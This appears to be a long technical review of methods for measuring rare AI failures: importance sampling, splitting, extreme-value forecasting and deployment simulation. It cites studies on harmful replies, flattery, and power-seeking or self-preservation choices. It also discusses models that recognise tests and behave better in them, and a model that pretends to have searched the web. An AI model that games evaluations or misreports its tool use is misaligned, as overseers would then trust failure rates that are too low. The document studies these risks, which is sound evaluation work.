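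A system that recognises tests and behaves better in them can also make the upper bound on its failure rate too low. Suppose an agent recognises 95 per cent of test rollouts as tests and never fails in those, but fails in 2 per cent of the others. Its failure rate in the test is 0.1 per cent, and 37 per cent of tests with 1,000 rollouts would show no failures. If it recognised nothing in real use as a test, it would fail twenty times as often there. An experimenter who knew the 95 per cent figure could correct the upper bound by dividing it by 0.05, as one would divide by a judge's sensitivity, but few experimenters could know it. If the agent recognises every test rollout, all 1,000 are clean for that same reason, and running more adds no evidence about what it does elsewhere.

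A model that recognises a test can also distort causal claims. An intervention that makes a scenario look more artificial may lower the failure rate only because the model recognises the test in more rollouts, and the effect would disappear in real use. Kaur points out that measuring a test method's success rate on a model known to be unsafe can mislead. If that model fails openly while the model under test recognises the evaluation, the measured rate will overstate the method's sensitivity on the latter.

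## Can failures too rare for plain sampling be measured?

Every estimate so far has relied on failures turning up by chance. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 this way, to within 10% of its true value, takes about a million rollouts. Engineers and physicists have long had the same problem with structures that almost never collapse and reactions that almost never happen, and two of their methods now work on AI systems. Importance sampling draws from a process that fails more often and corrects the estimate for the difference. Splitting divides the path to failure into stages, each of which is fairly common.

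### Sampling from a process that fails more often

Suppose someone asks a language model for help with forging a passport. The model nearly always opens its reply with a refusal, but with probability 0.0005 it opens with "Sure". It gives real help one time in five after "Sure" and never after a refusal. Its failure probability is therefore 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The experimenter builds an altered version that opens with "Sure" half the time and then continues exactly as the original would. Statisticians call such a substitute the proposal. Each reply gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. On average, 500 runs of the proposal would give this result:

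| Opening | Probability, original | Probability, proposal | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 250 | 50 |
| Refusal | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 1.999 | 250 | 0 |

The estimate adds up the weights w of the failing runs and divides by the number of runs:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w = 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001.

The proposal produces each harmful reply a thousand times as often as the original does, so each one counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure the original can.

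Its precision depends on how evenly the weight is spread over the failures. The weighted effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where both sums run over the failing runs, and the relative standard error is about √(1/n_eff − 1/n). Here all 50 failures have the same weight, so n_eff is 50 and the relative error is 13 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 556,000 runs to do as well.

In practice, weights differ between runs. If 49 of the 50 failures had a weight of 0.0005 and the last had 0.0255, the estimate would still be 0.0001, but about half of it would come from a single run. The effective sample size would drop to 3.8 and the relative error would rise to 51 per cent. The more common formula for effective sample size sums over all runs, not just the failures. In the passport example it gives 250, which measures how well the weighted runs represent the model's replies in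 general and is of little use for judging the failures.

### An unsafe copy of the model

The experimenter doesn't know in advance which openings lead to failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activations while it generates text. The difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction produces a version of the model that refuses less. Anyone with the model's weights can compute a reply's probability under both versions, and from these the importance weight.

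A copy that complied with every request would be a poor proposal, because it would write replies that the original almost never writes. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and letting the original take over after a set number of tokens. They choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the takeover point by searching on a tenth of the requests, then use the same settings for all of them.

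One study tested five safety-trained open models on the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, choosing the likeliest token at every step, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 per cent.

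Some of this rise could be false alarms from the language model that scored the replies. One false alarm per 10,000 acceptable replies would flag 63 per cent of requests, and importance sampling would count those errors too.

The 10,000 replies per request also served as the baseline. Most estimates from 1,000 steered replies were close to it, and the average log-ratio between estimate and baseline shrank faster than it did for plain samples of the same size. Angell and colleagues conclude that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that it can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

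The baseline is too small to confirm the last claim. If the true probability of failure is one in 10,000, the baseline contains one failure on average and none 37 per cent of the time. One failure in 10,000 samples gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.00025 to 0.056 per cent, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the baseline. Among the remaining requests with a true probability of one in 10,000, the baseline would average 1.6 times the true value, so even a perfect estimate would look too low. They acknowledge that the baseline is less reliable for rare failures. The comparison is convincing at 1 per cent, where the baseline has about a hundred failures, but at one in 10,000 it can show only rough agreement.

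A second experiment measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer trait.

### Learning where the failures are

Steering changes how the model replies to a fixed prompt. If failures depend on the situation, the experimenter can leave the system unchanged and choose the situations more cleverly.

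Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), searched for rare failures with a failure predictor, a network that estimates from the starting situation how likely an agent is to fail. A good agent fails too rarely to train the network, so they used failures from earlier stages of the agent's training. For a simulated humanoid that must stay standing, finding a fall took a median of 110,000 episodes with random starting positions and 33 with positions chosen using the predictor. The method assumes that an agent's early failures resemble its later ones, so the predictor would miss a failure mode that appears only in the finished agent.

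The experimenter turns the predictor into a probability estimate by drawing each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted failure probability. A situation that always produces a failure should therefore appear ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one that produces a failure 1 per cent of the time. Drawing it a hundred times as often would leave too few runs for the situations that produce failures only occasionally.

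In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random prompt would make a small language model choose a particular rare token. Importance sampling beat a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school maths problems that models almost always solve. They used nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. The model answers each problem several times and fails if the majority answer is wrong. These failures cluster heavily; on one template, 81 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

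The program starts by drawing all values equally often. After each round, it shifts probability towards the values that appeared in failures, and after ten rounds it uses the resulting distribution as a proposal. On the template with the number 35, this needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to get an interval of the same width. That was an outlier, since for every other combination of model and template the reduction was at most about 17-fold and often below fivefold, and in a few settings plain sampling was slightly better. Even these figures come from the best of several ways to divide the budget, and a new user would not know beforehand which way is best.

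Even when failures are strongly clustered, sampling the cluster more often can save few runs. Suppose one value occurs in 5 per cent of inputs but accounts for 80 per cent of failures. Drawing it more often measures those failures precisely but leaves fewer runs for the other 20 per cent, which then contribute most of the error. If the proposal changes only how often this value appears, it can reduce the number of runs needed by at most a factor of 2.5. If the value accounted for 99 per cent of failures, the limit would be about tenfold.

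Majority voting matters for the same reason. A larger vote removes occasional errors and leaves the mistakes the model makes every time. On the Gemini template, the saving was only 1.06-fold with four answers per vote, but 156-fold with sixteen.

Five nines means 99.999 per cent reliability, or one failure in 100,000. On one template, the three models' estimated failure rates ranged from 0.025 to 0.061 per cent, which is 25 to 61 times that rate. Where a million runs produced no failures, Kim and colleagues report the exact upper limit on the failure rate, 0.00053 per cent. That limit is low enough for five nines, but it comes from counting runs without failures. The program can't improve its proposal distribution until it has sampled a failure.

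### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting needs a score that rises as a rollout gets closer to failure. If one rollout in ten reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those fails, the failure probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

None of the three factors is hard to estimate. The version called subset simulation starts with 1,000 random situations, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and takes the lowest score among them as the first level. It then makes small random changes to those 100. If a changed situation still reaches the level, it joins the sample. Otherwise, the procedure counts the old one again. After 900 attempts there are again 1,000 situations, all at or above the first level, and the procedure repeats. The random changes must preserve relative probabilities, so that a situation twice as common as another before selection is still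 twice as common among those that reach the level.

If all runs were independent, three stages totalling 2,800 runs would estimate a probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 16 per cent. Plain sampling would need 37,000 runs for the same accuracy. The real error of the staged estimate is larger because situations descended from the same survivor resemble each other, as repeated rollouts of one scenario do.

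Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a splitting program called RARETRAP. It needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main target was runaway length, usually 20,000 tokens or more in reply to a short prompt, and on the open models they also measured extreme repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with the limit set at 6,000 tokens, the stages were:

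| Stage | Length to reach (tokens) | Share that reached it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,022 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2,243 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 23.3% | 0.000233 |

This took 3,700 evaluations. At that failure probability, 3,700 plain samples would have had a 42 per cent chance of containing no failure.

Eshra and colleagues say that RARETRAP can compute a probability from as few as 200 evaluations, but this applies only to common behaviours. The program first tries 200 random prompts. If at least 20 trigger the behaviour, it stops there, and the estimate comes from plain sampling. That happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The runs that used splitting took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

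Eshra and colleagues also compared splitting with plain sampling in four configurations. In all four, the average of five splitting runs fell within plain sampling's 95 per cent interval, as did most individual runs. They sensibly claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

The more serious limitation is that the probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts. RARETRAP makes each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens with the help of a second model's vocabulary. The result may be meaningless, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of these prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates also depend on the choice of second model. Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself on 5 per cent of prompts built with one vocabulary and on 0.09 per cent of those built with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their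 figures as a controlled comparison between models and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

Splitting can also vary the reply instead of the prompt. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make a kind of small change that would suit splitting, although their own method is a form of importance sampling. They cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, then accept or reject the result according to its score. They tested the method on how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

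Many safety failures have no natural score, unlike readability or length, because an agent either leaks a password or doesn't. The experimenter has to invent a score for near misses, and a badly chosen one can lead the search away from the failures.

### Half the truth, with a narrow interval

Suppose the passport model can also fail by opening with a refusal and then helping anyway. Each of the two failure modes has a probability of 5 in 100,000, so the total is still one in 10,000. To match this, "Sure" now has a probability of 0.00025, and real help follows it a fifth of the time.

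The experimenter uses the same kind of proposal, which opens with "Sure" half the time, and runs it 5,000 times. About 2,500 replies open with "Sure" and 500 of them fail. Each has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is

500 × 0.0005 / 5,000 = 0.00005.

The relative error appears to be 4 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 4.6 to 5.4 in 100,000, but the true value is 10 in 100,000.

The other 2,500 replies open with a refusal, and the expected number that go on to help is only 0.125. In 88 per cent of such studies, none does, and the experimenter reports half the true probability with great confidence. In nearly all the rest, exactly one does. It has a weight of about 2, so it adds 0.0004 to the estimate, which is then 4.5 times the true probability. The method is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

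In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how common this problem is. They drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and searched them for easily recognised features such as profanity, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. This gave them reliable probabilities, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, for 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour. They could then check how closely various proposals reproduced the real examples of each behaviour.

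No method produced realistic examples with little compute. Writing special prompts for the model took little compute, but its examples remained unlike the real ones however many prompts the program tried. Fine-tuning the model on real examples worked better, but finding those examples required millions of ordinary replies.

Xun and colleagues also used 960 draws from each proposal to estimate the behaviour's probability. The best prompting methods were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90 on average, and the best fine-tuned models by a factor of four, or slightly over three when mixed with the original model. The fine-tuned models were trained on about three million ordinary replies per task. Counting how often the behaviour appeared in those replies would have given even the rarest probability to within about 18 per cent.

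The number of draws that a proposal needs is roughly

e^KL / q,

where q is how often the proposal shows the behaviour and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its examples from the real ones. If q is one half, a divergence of 5 calls for about 300 draws and a divergence of 10 for about 44,000. Of the 4,968 proposals that showed the behaviour often enough to qualify, 1,394 needed fewer than the 960 draws they got, and their median error was only about 7 per cent. Most of the others came out too low, by more the further they were from having enough draws.

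Steering did poorly on this benchmark, passing the minimum rate of one example in ten draws on 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. In a larger set of 108 tasks, steering always passed for profanity and never for goblins. Angell and colleagues steered larger models along a direction already known to control refusal, so these results don't contradict theirs. But because success varies so much by behaviour, their success with harmful requests is weak evidence that steering would work for, say, sabotage by a coding agent.

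### Checks on a proposal

The effective sample size is the easiest check, but in the passport example it is a reassuring 500 in the studies that miss the second failure mode. It drops to 1.3 only when a reply showing that failure appears, and by then the experimenter can already see the problem.

Another check averages the weights of all runs, including those that don't fail. The average should be close to 1, and a much lower value means the proposal seldom samples some large part of the model's normal behaviour. In the example, the average is still 1 because the missing failures make up only 5 in 100,000 of the original model's replies, too few to affect it.

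Repeating the study with new random seeds doesn't help much either, because most repeats will give the same wrong answer. It is more useful to add a second proposal built differently, such as one that changes the prompt instead of the activations. If the two estimates differ by more than their intervals allow, the higher one is more likely to be right, since proposals with too few draws usually give estimates that are too low. Even if the estimates agree, both proposals may have missed the same failure mode.

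Real failures from other sources test a proposal more sharply. If a user reports a reply that opened with a refusal and then explained how to forge the passport, the experimenter can compute its weight without running anything. If the weight is 2 in a study of 5,000 runs, this one reply would have added 0.0004 to an estimate of 0.00005, so the proposal is clearly inadequate. Xun and colleagues tested their proposals in a similar way, with up to 250 real examples per task. This test can't be used for a failure that nobody has yet observed.

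Many experimenters also mix the original process into the proposal as a safeguard. Kim and colleagues drew 10, 30 or 50 per cent of their inputs from the original distribution, depending on the setting. With a 10 per cent share, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a single failure can dominate the estimate. Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives weaker protection. With equal shares, the largest possible weight doubles with every mixed token, reaching 32 after five tokens and about 10^15 after fifty, so it is important that they return to the original model early.

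Even a good mixture needs at least as many samples as plain sampling to rule out an unknown failure mode. The passport proposal matched the original model after every refusal, so its 2,500 refusals amount to a plain sample of that kind of reply. None of them contained a failure, but the probability of failure could still be as high as 0.12 per cent, 24 times the probability of the missing mode.

Importance sampling is thus better at showing that a failure probability is high than that it is low. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5 per cent of studies. If the experimenter fixed the proposal distribution before drawing the sample, dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95 per cent lower bound, however poor that distribution is. No similar rule gives an upper bound.

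A cautious upper bound has to combine importance sampling with ordinary sampling. In the example, importance sampling limits the known failure mode to 5.4 in 100,000. If 30,000 ordinary rollouts contain no failure of any other kind, the rule of three limits all other modes together to 10 in 100,000. We can have at least 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold, and their sum is 15.4 in 100,000, which is above the true total of 10 in 100,000. This takes 35,000 runs, far fewer than the million needed to measure the total precisely, but seven times as many as importance sampling alone.

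### A separate check for each condition

An intervention can change how a system fails as well as how often. Suppose the passport model originally fails in 10 out of 100,000 replies, always after "Sure". A developer then adds an instruction to begin every sensitive reply with a warning. Failures after "Sure" drop to 1 in 100,000, but in another 9 out of 100,000 replies the model now gives a warning and then helps anyway, so the total failure rate is unchanged.

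Under a proposal tuned to the original model, responses open with "Sure" half the time in both conditions. With 5,000 runs per condition, the developer would find about 500 failures in each and estimate failure rates of 10 in 100,000 without the instruction and 1 in 100,000 with it. Both estimates would appear to have a relative error of 4 per cent. In 80 per cent of such studies, the sample with the instruction would contain none of the new failures, and the developer would report that the instruction had made the model ten times safer even though it was useless.

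The same thing could happen with the maths problems. If Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a calculator, its errors with 35 × 43 would presumably disappear, and a proposal that concentrated on the number 35 would spend most of its runs on problems the model now solves. If 10 per cent of the runs used ordinary inputs, the proposal would measure the remaining failures little better than plain sampling with a tenth of the runs. Without those inputs, it might find no failures, and the calculator would appear to have removed them all.

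Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful reply. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request and estimated this probability for each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the most effective paraphrase. Plain sampling supported the high estimates, since paraphrases with high estimates produced harmful replies within fewer samples. It can't support the estimate of one in a million. If the steered copy missed some of the ways Phi-4 fails on the original wording, the 200,000-fold increase is overstated. The increase would still be large even if the original probability were a thousand times higher than estimated.

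Experimenters should therefore tune a proposal and compute the effective sample size separately for each condition. They can also draw half the runs in every condition from each of two tuned proposals and compute the weights against the mixture, as Dorman and colleagues do with their differently biased samples. The runs in each condition can then include failures that either proposal reaches, for at most about twice as many runs. If a failure mode appears only after the intervention and neither proposal reaches it, experimenters will still miss it unless each condition also has a plain sample large enough to contain it.

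## Can a small sample forecast failures it did not contain?

Unlike importance sampling and splitting, forecasting doesn't require the experimenter to produce failures first. The experimenter measures how close each test query came to causing a failure, looks at how that closeness rises among the worst queries, and extends the trend to the number of queries the system will receive in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed this method at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

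A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Suppose this probability is one in a thousand for one query and one in a billion for another. A test that samples one response to each will almost certainly miss the behaviour in both cases, although the first query is a million times as likely to produce it. If a set of 1,000 queries includes one with a probability of one in a thousand, a set of 100,000 may well include one with a higher probability.

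An experimenter can calculate the probability that a model writes a particular harmful sentence without ever seeing it do so. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in the sentence gives the exact chance, however small, and takes one pass through the network. Most of Jones and colleagues' tests on dangerous substances used the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. They also ran a smaller test that sampled many outputs per query and counted how many contained the key word.

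### From ten queries to a line

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. It then ranks the queries and estimates how rare each score is. Among M queries, the i-th highest score gets a survival probability (the chance that a new query scores higher) of i/(M + 1). For the ten highest scores, least squares fits the line

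log(survival probability) = a × ψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, the experimenter sets the survival probability to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts it back into a probability.

In an invented test of 999 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent, the tenth highest is 0.001 per cent, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line. The fit gives a = −4.51 and b = −15.62.

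| Rarity of the query | Log survival | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (tenth highest) | −4.61 | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| One in 1,000 (highest) | −6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −9.21 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −11.51 | −0.91 | 8.3% |

As powers of ten, the probabilities are 10^−5, 10^−3, 10^−1.8 and 10^−1.08, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.6. Sampling one output from each of the 999 queries would produce no failures at least 98 per cent of the time, yet the forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is 8.3 per cent.

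Jones and colleagues call this last quantity the worst-query risk. The same line also gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 32 million would fail more than half the time. The third quantity, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one output. In the example, it is above 50 per cent for 100,000 queries, because many small probabilities add up.

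### How close the forecasts came

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 10 chemical and 9 biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries about each. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the true values in the held-out queries. The worst-query test covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which means assuming that −log p is log-normal.

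In a second test, the "queries" were 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was its chance of choosing the misaligned option. The table converts the average error on a logarithmic scale into a typical factor of error.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
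|---|---|---|
| Substances, worst query | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Substances, behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Substances, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned actions, worst query | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 times | 12,500 times |

For the substances, the worst-query forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal fit. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten.

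An average error of a factor of 47 seems hard to reconcile with 72 per cent of forecasts falling within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must be off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. These errors concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02, but they would still matter to someone who expects billions of queries.

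The misaligned-action errors look small partly because many of the probabilities were already large, and no probability can exceed 1. A harder test uses only evaluation sets in which no system prompt raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50 per cent. On those sets, the line was off by a factor of about 1.5 and the log-normal fit by 1.9. When Jones and colleagues averaged the answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

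The log-normal fit does worst on behaviour frequency because ordinary queries determine its shape. A modest error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in the estimate of how far out the tail crosses a threshold. Using only the highest scores therefore improves the fit in the tail, but it leaves very few data points to determine the line.

### What ten points can support

In the invented example, if the top query had an elicitation probability of 0.3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 8 to 19 per cent. At 0.04 per cent, the forecast would drop to 5 per cent. Even if the tail were perfectly straight and the true value were 8.3 per cent, the most efficient estimate from ten points would fall between roughly 0.1 and 40 per cent in 95 per cent of studies, and a least-squares line is less efficient.

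Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular evaluation set, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. Meanwhile, an experimenter can draw several evaluation sets and see how much the forecasts differ. Averaging over many sets cut the typical error in behaviour frequency for the substances from a factor of six to a factor of about two and a half, though it requires many more queries.

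Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling introduces another error. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true probability of 0.5 per cent, and the experimenter samples 100 outputs from each. By chance, about two queries will show four failures and about a dozen will show three. The ten highest estimates will then be 3 or 4 per cent, and extending a line through them gives a forecast of 9 per cent for the worst of 100,000 queries, although no query's true probability exceeds 0.5 per cent. The forecast is too high because the method uses only the highest estimates, which are the ones chance has inflated most.

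Jones and colleagues tested repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries, taking 100 outputs per query and 500 where failures were scarce. Their forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of 1.5, while reusing the highest value in the evaluation set was typically off by a factor of 3. This is encouraging, but the test covered only failures common enough to show up in a few hundred outputs. To reduce the number of outputs needed, Jones and colleagues suggest no longer sampling queries that are clearly not among the worst, or using importance sampling.

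Later work has taken up both suggestions in some form. Angell and colleagues propose their steered-model estimates as inputs to the forecast, since these cover any harmful reply rather than only one fixed sentence. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests into 30 per cent for evaluation and 70 per cent for deployment, and predicted the worst deployment query well. But the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and paraphrases of the same request could fall into both. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, address the related problem of predicting results over very many attempts. They report that the standard fits have statistical flaws when data are limited, so they use a beta-binomial model instead and allocate more samples to the harder problems.

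*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecast. However, its own experiments measure how often a particular token is a model's most likely output on random inputs, not the probability that a fixed query produces a behaviour.

### When the tail bends

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name, the log survival probability is nearly linear far out in the tail. The theory does not establish which family a model's scores belong to, or whether ten scores out of 1,000 are far enough out. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with the scaling laws of model training.

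The most direct test so far is in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which used user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

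They trace the error partly to chance, which tends to make the forecast too high under the usual i/(M + 1) rule. On a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average rarer than one in 1,000, so the rule makes scores seem to climb faster with rarity than they do. This may be part of why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time. Curvature of the tail can make the forecast either too high or too low.

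The third source is a dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set happens to lack. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts had a more than 85 per cent chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the evaluation set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the attacks, fitting a better curve will not correct the forecast.

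Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits. On the toxic prompts, light training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. A developer might want a model that is easier to forecast, but this method can't help someone who wants to know how an existing model behaves, because it changes that model. They also point out that training against a score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

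Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building the evaluation set from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment. They concede that attackers may adapt to the model. Their argument about scale is less convincing. They checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, because obtaining true values for billions of queries would be too expensive, and they argue that going further takes only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and in their red-teaming experiment the forecasts overestimated by more the further they extrapolated.

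### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses the problem of unrepresentative queries and does not extrapolate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next response. A language model grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit checks for new kinds. The share of responses with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

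Realistic conversations also make it harder for the model to recognise a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and 5.4 per cent of real ones as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100 per cent for traditional tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, fixing the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it was closer in 8. Developers most need to know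 about these categories, but nobody can identify them before release.

The largest miss was "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, the number collected from the previous model, it corresponds to roughly three cases. Three cases would be compatible with a rate of at most 4.4 per 100,000, so sampling error cannot explain the miss. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Collecting more conversations would have narrowed the interval around the forecast without correcting the error.

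The comparison also can't reveal errors that the grader makes both before and after release. If the grader overlooks a kind of deception, the forecast and the measured rate can agree and both be too low.

OpenAI puts the method's limit of resolution at one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 conversations contain one case on average. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be found. For their audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release, Williams and colleagues assumed that the auditors would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types, they could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000. By the same calculation, a simulation of 200,000 conversations could rule out only types more common than one in 10,000. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not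 appear in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues recommend other methods for such risks.

### Forecasting an intervention's effect

Elicitation probabilities can reveal an intervention's effect even when every sampled output is clean in both conditions. Suppose a developer adds a safety instruction to the system prompt and computes the probabilities for the same 999 queries with and without it. The figures without the instruction come from the earlier example, and the figures with it are also invented.

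| Elicitation probability | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth highest of 999 queries | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| Highest of 999 queries | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Forecast for the worst of 10,000 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Forecast for the worst of 100,000 | 8.3% | 13% |

The instruction lowers all ten of the highest probabilities, but it lowers them most for the milder queries, which makes the line climb faster. At 100,000 queries, the forecast probability is higher with the instruction than without it. Each condition needs its own forecast, because a developer who fitted the line only without the instruction, then scaled it down by the improvement seen in the test, would wrongly predict that the instruction lowers the probability at 100,000 queries.

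With ten points per line, chance could easily produce the gap between 8.3 and 13 per cent. The measured part of the table is much more certain, because the developer can calculate exactly what the instruction did to each tested query. To claim that the instruction also makes the worst of 100,000 queries more dangerous, the developer would have to repeat both forecasts on fresh sets of queries and find the same order nearly every time. Even then, the claim would fail if the instruction made a new kind of query dangerous and none of the sets contained that kind.

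Deployment simulation suits interventions on more common failures. The developer can replay the same conversations with and without the instruction and compare the failure rates. With 200,000 responses per condition, the developer has 80 per cent power to detect a fivefold increase only if the lower rate is at least 1.5 in 100,000. The comparison covers only the next response, so it misses any effects the instruction has by changing what users write afterwards. The developer could measure how far the simulated environment distorts the rate of each failure category by simulating the model already in use, whose real rates are known. If the distortion multiplies both conditions' rates by the same factor, it cancels out of the risk ratio. However, an instruction about web searches could change that factor, because it alters how the model uses tools that the simulation reproduces badly.

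## What must a report state for its causal claim to be judged?

The main guide to precision in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* is the number of rollouts, usually 1,000, but it isn't always clear what that number counts. For the maze, it seems to be the total over four combinations of floor and pill, or about 250 each. For the memory test, Déletang and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts "for each case" without saying what a case is. They pushed the agent to the opposite wall in about half of the rollouts. If pushed and unpushed rollouts were the two cases, each combination of starting cue and push would have had about 500 rollouts, and a combination without errors would give 501/502, or 0.998. Most entries for the agent with a memory are 0.996, which fits 250 rollouts per combination, so a case was probably an agent.

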